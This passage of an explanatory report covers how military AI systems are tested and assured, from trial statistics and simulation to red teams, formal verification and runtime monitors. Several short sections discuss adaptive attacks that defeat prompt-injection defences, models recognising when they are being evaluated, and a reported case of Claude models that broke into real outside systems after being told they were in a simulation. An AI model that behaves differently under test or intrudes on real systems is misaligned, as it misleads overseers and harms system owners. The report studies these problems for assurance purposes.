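To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, testers need 299 trials without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995. At this confidence level, the number of trials needed is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

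The 95 percent figure means that a drone that fails 1 percent of the time or more would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. A drone that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being good enough, because that also depends on what share of the drones tested are bad.

A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted level, would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22 percent of the time. The test would reject even a drone that fails once in a thousand trials about a quarter of the time. Testers can reject fewer good systems by allowing a failure or two, but they then need more trials. The table shows how many trials are needed for 95 percent confidence.

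| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | At most one failure | At most two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

If one of the 299 trials fails, the testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 percent. A team that planned to stop at 299 gives the drone a second chance to pass if it extends the test to 473 trials because of the failure and applies the next column. A drone with a 1 percent failure rate would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5, so the testers have to set the rule for passing before they begin. If the developer retrains the model to remove the fault, the new model is untested, and the count starts again unless somebody can show that the retraining changed nothing else.

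A system that has to work in several conditions needs many more trials. If testers spread 299 trials over a dozen combinations of terrain, weather and jamming, each combination gets about 25. Twenty-five successes show only that the failure rate in that combination is below about 11 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent in each of the twelve combinations takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials without a failure. A drone that failed once in a thousand trials in every combination would have just a 3 percent chance of achieving that. Allowing two failures in each combination raises its chance of passing to 73 percent but requires 7,536 trials, which would take more than two years at ten flights a day.

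In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do. Driving that far would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, running day and night.

All of these figures are valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose a team makes its 299 flights over 30 days, and all the flights on a given day succeed or fail together because of the weather and that day's settings. The team then has about 30 independent observations, which show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 percent. The trials must also resemble the missions, so the results can become irrelevant if an opponent starts using a new kind of net.

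### Designed experiments

DOT&E recommends designed experiments, which vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern to get more information from each trial. Suppose testers want to know how seven conditions, such as snow, darkness, netting and jamming, affect a detector. If each is either present or absent, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, but a standard design needs only eight. Each condition is present in four of the eight runs and is balanced against the other six, so analysts can use all eight runs to estimate the effect of each condition.

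The eight-run design saves runs by assuming that the effects simply add up. If snow and netting do little separately but blind the detector together, the damage will appear to come from one of the other five conditions. A sixteen-run design separates the effects of single conditions from those of pairs, but it still can't separate all the pairs from one another. Combinatorial testing, which the manual also mentions, instead covers every pair of conditions, or every group of three, in at least one run. This is a good way to discover that a combination causes trouble, but one or two runs per combination give little information about how often it does.

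The assumption that a system will work between tested conditions is harder to defend for machine learning. Testers can use physics to predict how an artillery shell will behave between two temperatures at which it worked. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's developmental test office, explains that testers have no such theory for learned models, whose outputs can change chaotically after small changes in the input. A detector that works in light fog and in heavy fog will probably work in moderate fog, but nothing guarantees it. Designed experiments are therefore better at finding which conditions matter than at certifying performance between the test points.

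### Simulation and its validity

Live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible, according to DOT&E, so simulation has to supply many of the trials. A simulator can fly a drone ten thousand times in a night and include situations too dangerous or rare for a test range. Exercises often combine live testing with simulation. During the US Army's Project Convergence exercise in July 2026, a computer network linked soldiers in the field, people operating simulators and units that existed only in software. According to DVIDS's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, an Army news release, a team of more than 100 used simulation to add neighbouring divisions and a larger enemy, because the Army could not have assembled them in the desert.

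Before anyone relies on a simulator, specialists have to verify, validate and accredit it. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks its results against the real world. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulator for a particular use. Validation is the hardest of these for AI systems, because a simulated image may lack the details that cause the model to make errors. For example, if the simulator leaves out dust on the lens, tests in it will miss failures caused by dust.

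What simulated flights can show about a drone's real failure rate depends heavily on how the simulator is checked against live flights. Suppose a drone completes 10,000 simulated flights without a failure, which shows that its failure rate in the simulator is below about 0.03 percent. Testers then repeat 30 of those flights with a real drone, and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly. The simulator could still be wrong about as many as 9.5 percent of flights. Since the real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the simulator's error rate, the testers have established only that it is below roughly 10 percent, and another million simulated flights would barely lower that limit.

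Testers can learn more from each flight by comparing measurements with the simulator's predictions instead of only counting hits and misses. If the simulator predicts how far each drone will land from its target, 30 flights give 30 distances to compare, and testers will see a consistent error of a few metres long before a drone misses completely. But analysts then have to make assumptions about how these distances vary, and those assumptions are weakest for the rare large misses that matter most. Engineers can also use a crude simulator of uncertain accuracy to find failures, as long as they confirm each one on a real vehicle.

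### Testing against an opponent who adapts

Some trials include the countermeasures that an opponent already uses. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones against jamming and false navigation signals. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that two of the four companies on the project attended. The other two were Ukrainian firms whose drones were already flying in the war. Combat is more realistic than a test range, but on a range the testers know what was in front of the drone and which signals it received.

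Testers also use red teams, because an opponent who studies the system and changes tactics is harder to prepare for than a known jammer. A red team looks for failures on purpose, so its results do not give a failure rate. If 12 of its 40 attacks succeed, this does not mean the drone has a 30 percent failure rate, because the number of successes also depends on the team's skill and effort. Testers can then measure how often a particular attack works, but the failure rate in a war also depends on how often the enemy uses it.

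A red-team exercise that finds no flaws is harder to interpret than one that finds some, because the system may be robust or the team may have had only two days and no access to the software. The team's report is useful to an approving official only if it states who the attackers were, what they knew about the system, how long they worked and what they tried.

Defences against attacks on models have repeatedly proved weaker than their developers' tests suggested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers. An attacker normally builds an adversarial pattern by calculating how each small change in the picture would affect the model's scores. Seven of the defences relied on disrupting this calculation, which made standard attacks fail but left the model's weakness in place. The paper's new attacks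 got around the disruption, defeating six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Much the same has since happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Earlier tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. These were laboratory experiments, and an enemy may not get as many attempts or learn as much about the defence. They still show that a defence's score against a fixed list of attacks is close to useless for predicting how it will perform against people who know the list. The manual's requirement to test for poisoning and deception would be much stronger if the red team could study the finished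 defence before designing its attacks.

### Field trials that found faults

Several trials of the US Navy's robot boats in 2025 went wrong in ways that tests of single components would probably have missed. In May, more than a dozen boats running Lattice, the defence company Anduril's control software, failed to follow their instructions and so idled automatically. The account comes from The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as summarised in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A blog post retelling the story, Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, adds that the Navy had tried to launch 30 boats, that crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning, and that the Navy considered the exercise safely handled.

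Idling is a reasonable fallback for one boat with confused instructions, but a dozen boats idling at once obstruct every other vessel nearby and would be easy targets in a battle. This is the common-mode failure described earlier, and testers who launched the boats one at a time would have had little chance of seeing how serious it could be.

An accident at a Californian harbour the following month had a simpler cause. A support boat was towing a robot boat out to sea when the robot's autonomous mode switched on. The software, made by L3Harris, had to keep the boat 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible on a tow rope. The robot accelerated, swerved from side to side and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain escaped serious injury. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be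 enabled* (2026), reports that an operator on the dock had disabled the safety lock by mistake. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

The 80-metre rule would have passed any test of collision avoidance in open water. It became dangerous only when combined with a rope and a mistaken command. In a July test, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit it and ran over its deck. A Reuters report carried by TRT World, *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both this collision and the earlier capsizing on a combination of software failures and human error.

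Anduril has answered its critics by arguing that trials exist to find faults. After two of its Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November 2025, spokesperson Shannon Prior told Reuters that test failures were "natural – and intentional". The company says that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

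Anduril is right that development tests are meant to expose faults, which can then be fixed before anyone's life depends on the drone. A programme that never produces a failure is probably avoiding difficult conditions. But this gives a buyer no reason to think the drone is reliable. Prior said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results, and Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed. If two of 20 comparable flights crashed, the true failure rate could be as high as 28 percent, but if two of 2,000 did, it would be below about 0.3 percent. Even the total number of flights would not be enough, because the design changes during development and early flights may have tested a different version.

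### Project Convergence, July 2026

The largest recent trial was held at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tried more than 90 technologies and concepts, many of them connected with Next Generation Command and Control, a new Army network that uses AI to support commanders' decisions. The Army planned to use the results to decide what to buy, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. An experienced US regiment played the enemy and was free to choose its own moves. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) reports that a British brigadier, Karen Peek, said this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

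Heat caused some of the most obvious problems at the exercise. Drones overheated in the sun, and soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in ice water over hot equipment. Ridges cut radio links. The enemy's jammers disrupted the video until pilots flew higher, though a larger Shadow drone kept its connection during one attempt to disrupt it. Soldiers carried eleven batteries to an observation post on the first day but soon settled on two. These details come mostly from DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there. Anduril acknowledged that its Bolt-M drone had overheated and said it was changing its procedures, software and cooling.

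Other observations are harder to use. One soldier had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers had chosen shorter flights because the airspace was crowded, so this does not show that the advertised range is wrong. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area to see how soldiers managed without them, which was realistic but made faults difficult to diagnose. Joe Ailinger, a spokesperson for the drone maker Teledyne FLIR, questioned one soldier's complaint about a delay in the system and said operators had received very little training. Army evaluators compare soldiers' reports with the system's digital logs to separate operator error from malfunction.

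The exercise revealed less about AI than its size suggests. Soldiers flew the drones for limited periods and did not make full use of their autonomous functions or AI tools, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Sky News Arabia. If heat forces a drone to land, testers cannot learn how well it recognises targets. Military officials also said that data-sharing technology had cut the time for planning missions and briefing units by two-thirds, but that figure does not show whether the plans were as good as before.

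Alex Miller, the chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said the exercise had let the Army check companies' claims. Senior leaders called the exercise a success on the day it ended. In August the Army's test command was still working on its results for the new network. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that the corps was receiving a baseline version by 21 September. Early fielding can be sensible if the old network is worse or if the units receiving the new one will produce better evidence. The exercise supports the view that the network was worth developing further, but ten days with one division in one desert cannot show how often the network will fail in a cold, wet country against an enemy with more jammers.

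### General-purpose models

The statistics above suit a system with one task and a clear definition of failure. A large language model in a headquarters may summarise reports, compare plans and draft a legal argument in a single day. If a staff uses it for 50 kinds of task, showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each would take at least 14,950 trials, and someone would have to decide what counts as a failed summary. Test questions are often variations on a few templates, so a thousand questions may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

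The manual excludes generative AI (which includes language models) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) until procedures for testing them mature. The 2025 guidebook on AI leaves the problems of testing generative AI to future editions. The most detailed US testing rules therefore do not cover the type of model that already helps to select targets in Maven.

Frequent updates make test results go out of date, so testers have to decide what to repeat. They can rerun automated questions on each new version within hours and look at every answer that has changed. Exercises with human staff take much longer to repeat, so testers need to judge which earlier findings still apply. An update to the model might invalidate a finding that it never invents a grid reference, but probably wouldn't invalidate a finding that officers overlook a small warning light.

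A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Those models are now old, and recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if a model does behave better in tests, more tests of the same kind will not correct the result, because none of them shows how it behaves in use. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted evidence to the contrary and broke into real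 outside systems.

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a way to evaluate new models as quickly as companies release them. They wanted a "harness", a common testing framework into which an evaluator could plug any developer's model. According to Peck in Military Times, the harness would score models against benchmarks for particular missions, attack them automatically with hostile prompts, and run repeatable simulations of stress and failing networks. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together.

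Such a harness would handle updates well, since a new model could go through the same tests on the day of its release. Its automated attacks would share the weakness of any fixed list unless people kept inventing new ones. Developers would also learn to do well on benchmarks that never changed. The manual's rule that testers withhold part of their data would be just as useful here.

Comparing people and AI would be the most valuable part and the hardest to automate. Suppose a staff working alone completes 60 percent of its simulated missions, and using AI raises that to 70 percent. Evaluators would need about 356 missions for each arrangement, or more than a thousand for all three, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. They could run fewer missions by giving several staffs the same scenarios, but they would still need officers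 with time to take part, and again after any update that changed how people use the model.

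## What mathematical guarantees cover

Tests cannot cover every picture a drone might take, but a mathematical guarantee can cover untested pictures as long as its assumptions hold. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and limits how often that set leaves out the true one. Certified robustness shows that small changes to an input cannot change the label a model gives it. Formal verification proves that a network, or a vehicle it steers, always satisfies a stated rule.

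### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. According to the National Academies, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania explained it to the Army workshop with grainy pictures of small animals. Software may be unable to distinguish between a squirrel, a weasel and a muskrat, but it can confidently rule out a truck. Similarly, a set such as "launcher or fuel truck" could give a commander a reason to take a second look.

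The method needs a trained model and *n* labelled examples that the developers kept out of its training. The developers choose a score that measures how badly a label fits a picture, for instance one minus the model's confidence in that label. They calculate the score of the correct label for every held-out example and sort the results from smallest to largest. If α is the error rate they will accept, the threshold is the score in position

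⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the software returns every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 examples and α = 0.05, the position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If a new picture comes from the same source as the held-out ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 950 of those places the score is within the threshold, so the set contains the correct label at least 95 percent of the time. This holds regardless of how the model works or how good it is. However, a poor model produces large sets, and a set that lists every type of vehicle is useless to an operator even though it always contains the correct label.

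The 95 percent is an average over all kinds of pictures, so the sets can fail completely on a rare kind and still meet it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. If the sets contain the correct label for 9,500 of the other 9,900 vehicles and for none of the launchers, coverage is exactly 95 percent. Roth warned the workshop that any group smaller than 5 percent of the population could have no coverage.

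Developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each label. They would then include "launcher" in a set whenever its score is within a threshold based only on held-out launchers. At α = 0.05 this takes at least 19 launchers, because with 18 the threshold would have to be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Even with 19, the threshold covers fewer than 85 percent of launchers in the long run about one time in twenty. A 99 percent guarantee takes at least 99 launchers, and pictures of enemy launchers are scarce.

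Groups can also overlap, since a launcher may be under a net, in snow and imaged by an unfamiliar sensor. Roth described "multivalid" methods, which aim for 95 percent coverage within every group on a list, even where the groups overlap. They aim for that coverage among netted launchers only if someone has thought to list them as a group.

The ranking argument does not hold under distribution shift. Suppose that in snow the correct label's score exceeds the threshold in 40 percent of pictures. Coverage in snow is then 60 percent, and nothing on the screen shows this. One variant, weighted conformal prediction, gives more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new conditions. It requires an estimate of how the conditions have changed, and it cannot help if the held-out set contains no pictures taken in snow.

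Adaptive conformal inference does without that estimate. After each prediction the software learns the truth, then makes its next sets slightly larger if the last one missed and slightly smaller if it did not. Whatever the data, the average error rate over *T* predictions stays within

(1 − α + γ) / (γT)

of the target, where γ is the size of each adjustment, α is below one half, and the software starts at the target. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05 this comes to 96/*T*, so it takes 9,600 predictions with known answers to guarantee an average within one percentage point. In practice the average usually settles sooner. But after a strike behind enemy lines, the force may never learn the answer.

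Roth's algorithm handles both overlapping groups and unexpected shifts, but its guarantee is also a long-run one. Observed coverage approaches the target as examples accumulate, so the guarantee offers little assurance to the first crew that encounters a new kind of camouflage.

### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness proves that no change below a certain size can alter a model's label for a particular input. Randomised smoothing is one of the few ways to get such certificates for large image classifiers. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise at a chosen level σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

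Let *p*_A be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and *p*_B an upper limit on the probability for the runner-up. The voting procedure then gives the same label to every picture within a distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of the original. To measure the distance, engineers square the change in each number, add up the squares and take the square root. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote cannot change much.

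For example, let σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

A distance of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.64 evenly over all of them, each changes by about 0.0017, less than half a step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

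Suppose the distant tank described earlier, 30 pixels long, has a sticker three pixels wide and three high. If the sticker changes each of the 27 numbers in those pixels by 0.5, the distance is √(27 × 0.25) ≈ 2.6, about four times the certified radius. If the tank covers 30 by 12 pixels and repainting it changes each number by 0.2, the distance is about 6.6. A certificate for small changes to pixels therefore does not cover ordinary camouflage, which makes large changes to many pixels.

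A decoy is outside the certificate because it is a new object, not a small change to a picture of something else. Smoothing may certify the label "launcher" with a large radius for a decoy, or for a fuel truck that the classifier mistakes for a launcher, because the certificate concerns only whether the label is stable.

Certificates also take a lot of computing, because engineers have to estimate p_A from the votes on many copies. If all of 1,000 copies receive the same label, they can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.23. Ten thousand unanimous copies would raise the radius only to 1.60. A drone that classifies 30 pictures a second would need 33 seconds to classify 1,000 copies of one frame. If it runs the plain model to save time, the certificate does not apply, because the proof covers only the voting procedure. Engineers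 can enlarge the radius with more noise, but heavy noise hides small targets.

Researchers are extending randomized smoothing to other kinds of input. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses mixed kinds of change, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models. Certificates for text often hold only if an attacker replaces no more than a set number of words. Such certificates don't cover an opponent who inserts a whole paragraph of false instructions.

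### Verifying a neural network

Formal verification starts with a property, which specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output. The verifier either proves that the condition holds for all inputs within those ranges, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, is a standard test case. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 internal units. One property is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

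A very small network shows how such a proof works. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let the network calculate

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that considers them separately can show only that *y* is at most 2. It therefore splits the range at zero. When *x* is positive the second term is zero, when *x* is negative the first term is zero, and in both cases *y* is at most 1. Those two cases prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

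Larger networks need far more cases. If each of 50 units might or might not output zero, there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Modern verifiers avoid checking most of them by calculating tighter limits before they split the problem into cases.

An annual contest shows what these tools can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The problems range from ACAS Xu to VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For image classifiers, the tools usually try to prove that the label stays the same when the pixels of a given picture change slightly, so a proof, like a smoothing certificate, doesn't cover camouflage or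 decoys. Some language models are more than a thousand times larger than VGG16, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a good summary that a tool could check their output against.

Verifiers can also be wrong, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict but awards ten for a right one. Rounding is another problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Under earlier rules, one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample that slightly broke the input limits, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the software and processor that run the network. A proof also no longer applies if engineers compress the network afterwards.

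### Verifying a vehicle that steers by camera

Each decision a vehicle makes changes what its sensors pick up next, so to prove that it avoids a collision, engineers need equations for its motion as well as its neural network. Controllers that receive estimates of position and speed are usually small and relatively easy to verify, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). A controller that receives camera images is much harder to verify, because the proof needs a mathematical description of every image the camera might produce.

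*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small image generator. The generator's inputs are the vehicle's state and physical conditions such as lighting, each within a fixed range. The verifier divides the possible starting states into cells and first runs simulations from each cell to look for a failure. If it finds none, it calculates limits, step by step, on the images the generator could produce, the commands that could follow and the states the vehicle could reach. These limits loosen with each step, so the verifier also analyses several steps together and works backwards from the unsafe states.

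The procedure was tested on emergency braking, using an image generator from earlier research. It settled every cell, including the 38 percent of the state space that the best previous verifier had left open. On a colour version of the problem, which had no published verification results, it settled more than 80 percent with the new generator. Settled cells include those where the verifier found a failure, so these figures don't measure how safe the vehicle is.

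Akinwande and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for the real vehicle only to the extent that the model of its surroundings is accurate. The proof does not cover smoke, for example, if the generator never produces it. The guarantee also covers only one manoeuvre, emergency braking. On a battlefield, engineers would have to describe the possible actions of an opponent who is trying to do something they left out.

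### What Assured Autonomy demonstrated

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried to combine proofs made during design with checks during operation. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the programme's first 18 months. In a test with Boeing, learned software taxied a small aircraft. The assurance tools routed the aircraft around obstacles they detected and stopped it when something obscured the camera. In separate simulations of taxiing, researchers found conditions in which a network steered the aircraft off the runway, and they used these failures to retrain the network.

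HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a driverless off-road vehicle. Its engineers built mathematical models of the learned components and used a computer to check safety proofs about them. A monitor then measured how far the vehicle departed from those models as it drove. This is sensible because the proofs apply only while the vehicle behaves as the models predict, and the monitor can warn when it doesn't. In a third demonstration, an undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map and used much less time and energy than before.

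DARPA published no failure rates with these results, and the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) states that the methods of the time could not verify and certify aircraft with learned components, and demonstrates monitors and fallback controllers instead.

### AI Quantified and the search for guarantees on language models

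DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) programme seeks mathematical guarantees for generative AI. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), stated that there were no methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do. DARPA planned two 18-month phases. Some teams develop theories that predict a model's performance on problems it has not been tested on, and others check the predictions. The work covers single problems, classes of problems, and which model design suits a given class. For single problems, DARPA wants predictions within 5 percent of the measured value. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for a toolkit that tests these theories on full-scale models.

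On the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme, DARPA argues that quizzes are a poor way to evaluate AI because a model might answer differently if someone reworded the question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study with AIQ funding, has since measured this by giving 13 language models several wordings of the same factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for some models the answers to up to 23 percent of questions switched between right and wrong. People who checked a sample agreed that 92 to 98 percent of the rewordings kept the meaning, so a few of the switches may have been justified. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, are now old, but a headquarters could run the same check on a current model by having several officers phrase one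 request in their own words.

A team from the University of Maryland and New York University is working on a guarantee for this problem with $1.8 million from DARPA. The team plans to use smoothing to keep answers stable when the wording changes, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Soheil Feizi, a team member who also worked on the rewording study, describes the goal as "a certifiable safety net".

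Another AIQ-funded result comes closer to the programme's target for predictions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions and the answers of other models. With eight questions per task, the best method's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.073 on one collection of benchmarks and 0.050 on another. Averaging the eight scores gave errors of 0.092 and 0.081. The improvement could save money on testing, but many predictions still miss by more than 5 percent. The paper's main theorem shows that, given data on enough other models, the new method predicts at least as well as an older one. The theorem does not guarantee any model's performance, and the benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, law and translation.

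AIQ's manager, Patrick Shafto, wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk, that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". AIQ has so far produced better measurements and predictions, but no published guarantee that a commander could apply to a language model in a headquarters.

### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long mathematical proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step. This removes much of the expert labour that made formal proofs too expensive for most military software. Such proofs are promising for the ordinary code around a model, such as the code that keeps a drone inside an approved area or stops a weapon from arming too early. Engineers could also have an AI prove that a program that verifies neural networks is free of certain errors, so they would not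 have to trust its programmers to have avoided them.

The gain is smaller for the network itself. If a recogniser sometimes mistakes a truck for a launcher, no proof system can establish that it never does. Even when a property is true, proving it for a large network may require checking an enormous number of cases. The checker also does not test whether the description of the outside world is accurate. If the equations for a drone's motion ignore wind, the drone can hit a tree even when every step of the proof is correct.

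Designers could instead build systems that are easier to reason about. DARPA's *CLARA* describes a programme that aims to integrate machine learning tightly with automated reasoning, so that proofs cover more of what the system does. DARPA (2026) expected the programme to start on 22 June, so it is too early to know whether such designs work in the field.

### The specification problem

A proof covers the property someone wrote down, which may differ from the mission's goal. Suppose a commander wants to stop every launcher in a valley from firing. An engineer might turn this into a requirement to detect launchers, then to label a set of test pictures correctly, and finally to keep the labels the same when the pixels change slightly. A verifier can prove that the system meets this last requirement even if it misses launchers hidden under nets and they fire.

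The 80-metre rule that led a robot boat to capsize the boat towing it in California had a similar gap. A proof that the robot always steers away from anything closer than 80 metres would have been correct, but the rule had no exception for when the robot was being towed.

The same problem arises in training a model when the training objective fails to capture what people intended. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda written with other agencies and AI companies, calls this goal misspecification. It separates this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. A proof that a model maximises its training objective would not rule out either problem.

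Formal languages have also limited what engineers could specify. Ladner and colleagues report that until 2026, the verification contest's standard language could not express properties that involve running the same network twice. The new version can, so engineers can use it to specify, for example, that a threat score never falls as a missile comes closer, which requires comparing two outputs.

The scope of a claim needs as much care as its wording. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) claim assurance for a system only while it operates within its defined scope. An official who receives a proof should therefore ask what property it establishes, in plain language, and what range of inputs and model of the world it assumes, then show all three to someone who knows the mission.

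The strike on the school in Minab would have satisfied a property that many people would accept at first reading, that a missile lands only on approved coordinates. A better property would be that the software refuses any target unless someone has confirmed its classification from a recent image. Engineers could prove that about ordinary code, and it would have blocked this target, whose record was about ten years out of date. The guarantee would still depend on a person recognising a playground in the image.

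## Safeguards that work during the mission

Tests and proofs always leave some situations uncovered. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) attributes this gap to open environments, distribution shift and incomplete models, and proposes closing it with safeguards that operate during use. The central one is a runtime monitor, a component that checks the AI as it runs and triggers a warning, a refusal or a fallback. With a good fallback, the mission can continue if the AI fails. For example, a drone can still send video to a pilot if its target recogniser fails in fog.

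### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Softmax scores do not measure how unfamiliar a picture is, so a monitor needs another signal. In one method, developers record the numbers that the network's later layers calculate for the training pictures. During the mission, the monitor measures how far a new picture's numbers are from the nearest recorded ones and raises an alert if the distance exceeds a threshold. Another method runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement between them as a warning.

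These methods work best on large changes, such as mud on the lens. A snow-covered fuel truck is harder to flag, because the features that lead the network to misclassify it as a launcher can also place it close to the launchers in the training set. A good decoy may raise no alert because it looks familiar. The National Academies concluded in 2023 that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

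Many of these monitors are themselves built with machine learning, as *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out, so someone has to show that they work too. A monitor trained on the same images as the model may miss the same things. The National Academies recommend that testers simulate a backdoor attack to make the model fail, then check whether the monitor detects the failure. This is a good test, but it covers only the failures that testers think of.

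### Abstention

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. The table shows what might happen if it passes the cases it is least confident about to a person.

| Vehicles labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

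To cut the error rate from 10 to 2 percent, the staff has to label half the vehicles itself. The improvement also depends on informative confidence scores, because with random scores the error rate would stay near 10 percent however often the model abstained.

The right threshold depends on the harm done by each outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is right, *L* the harm from a wrong answer and *A* the harm from giving none. Answering causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*L*, so the model should abstain when that exceeds *A*, which means when

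p < 1 − A/L

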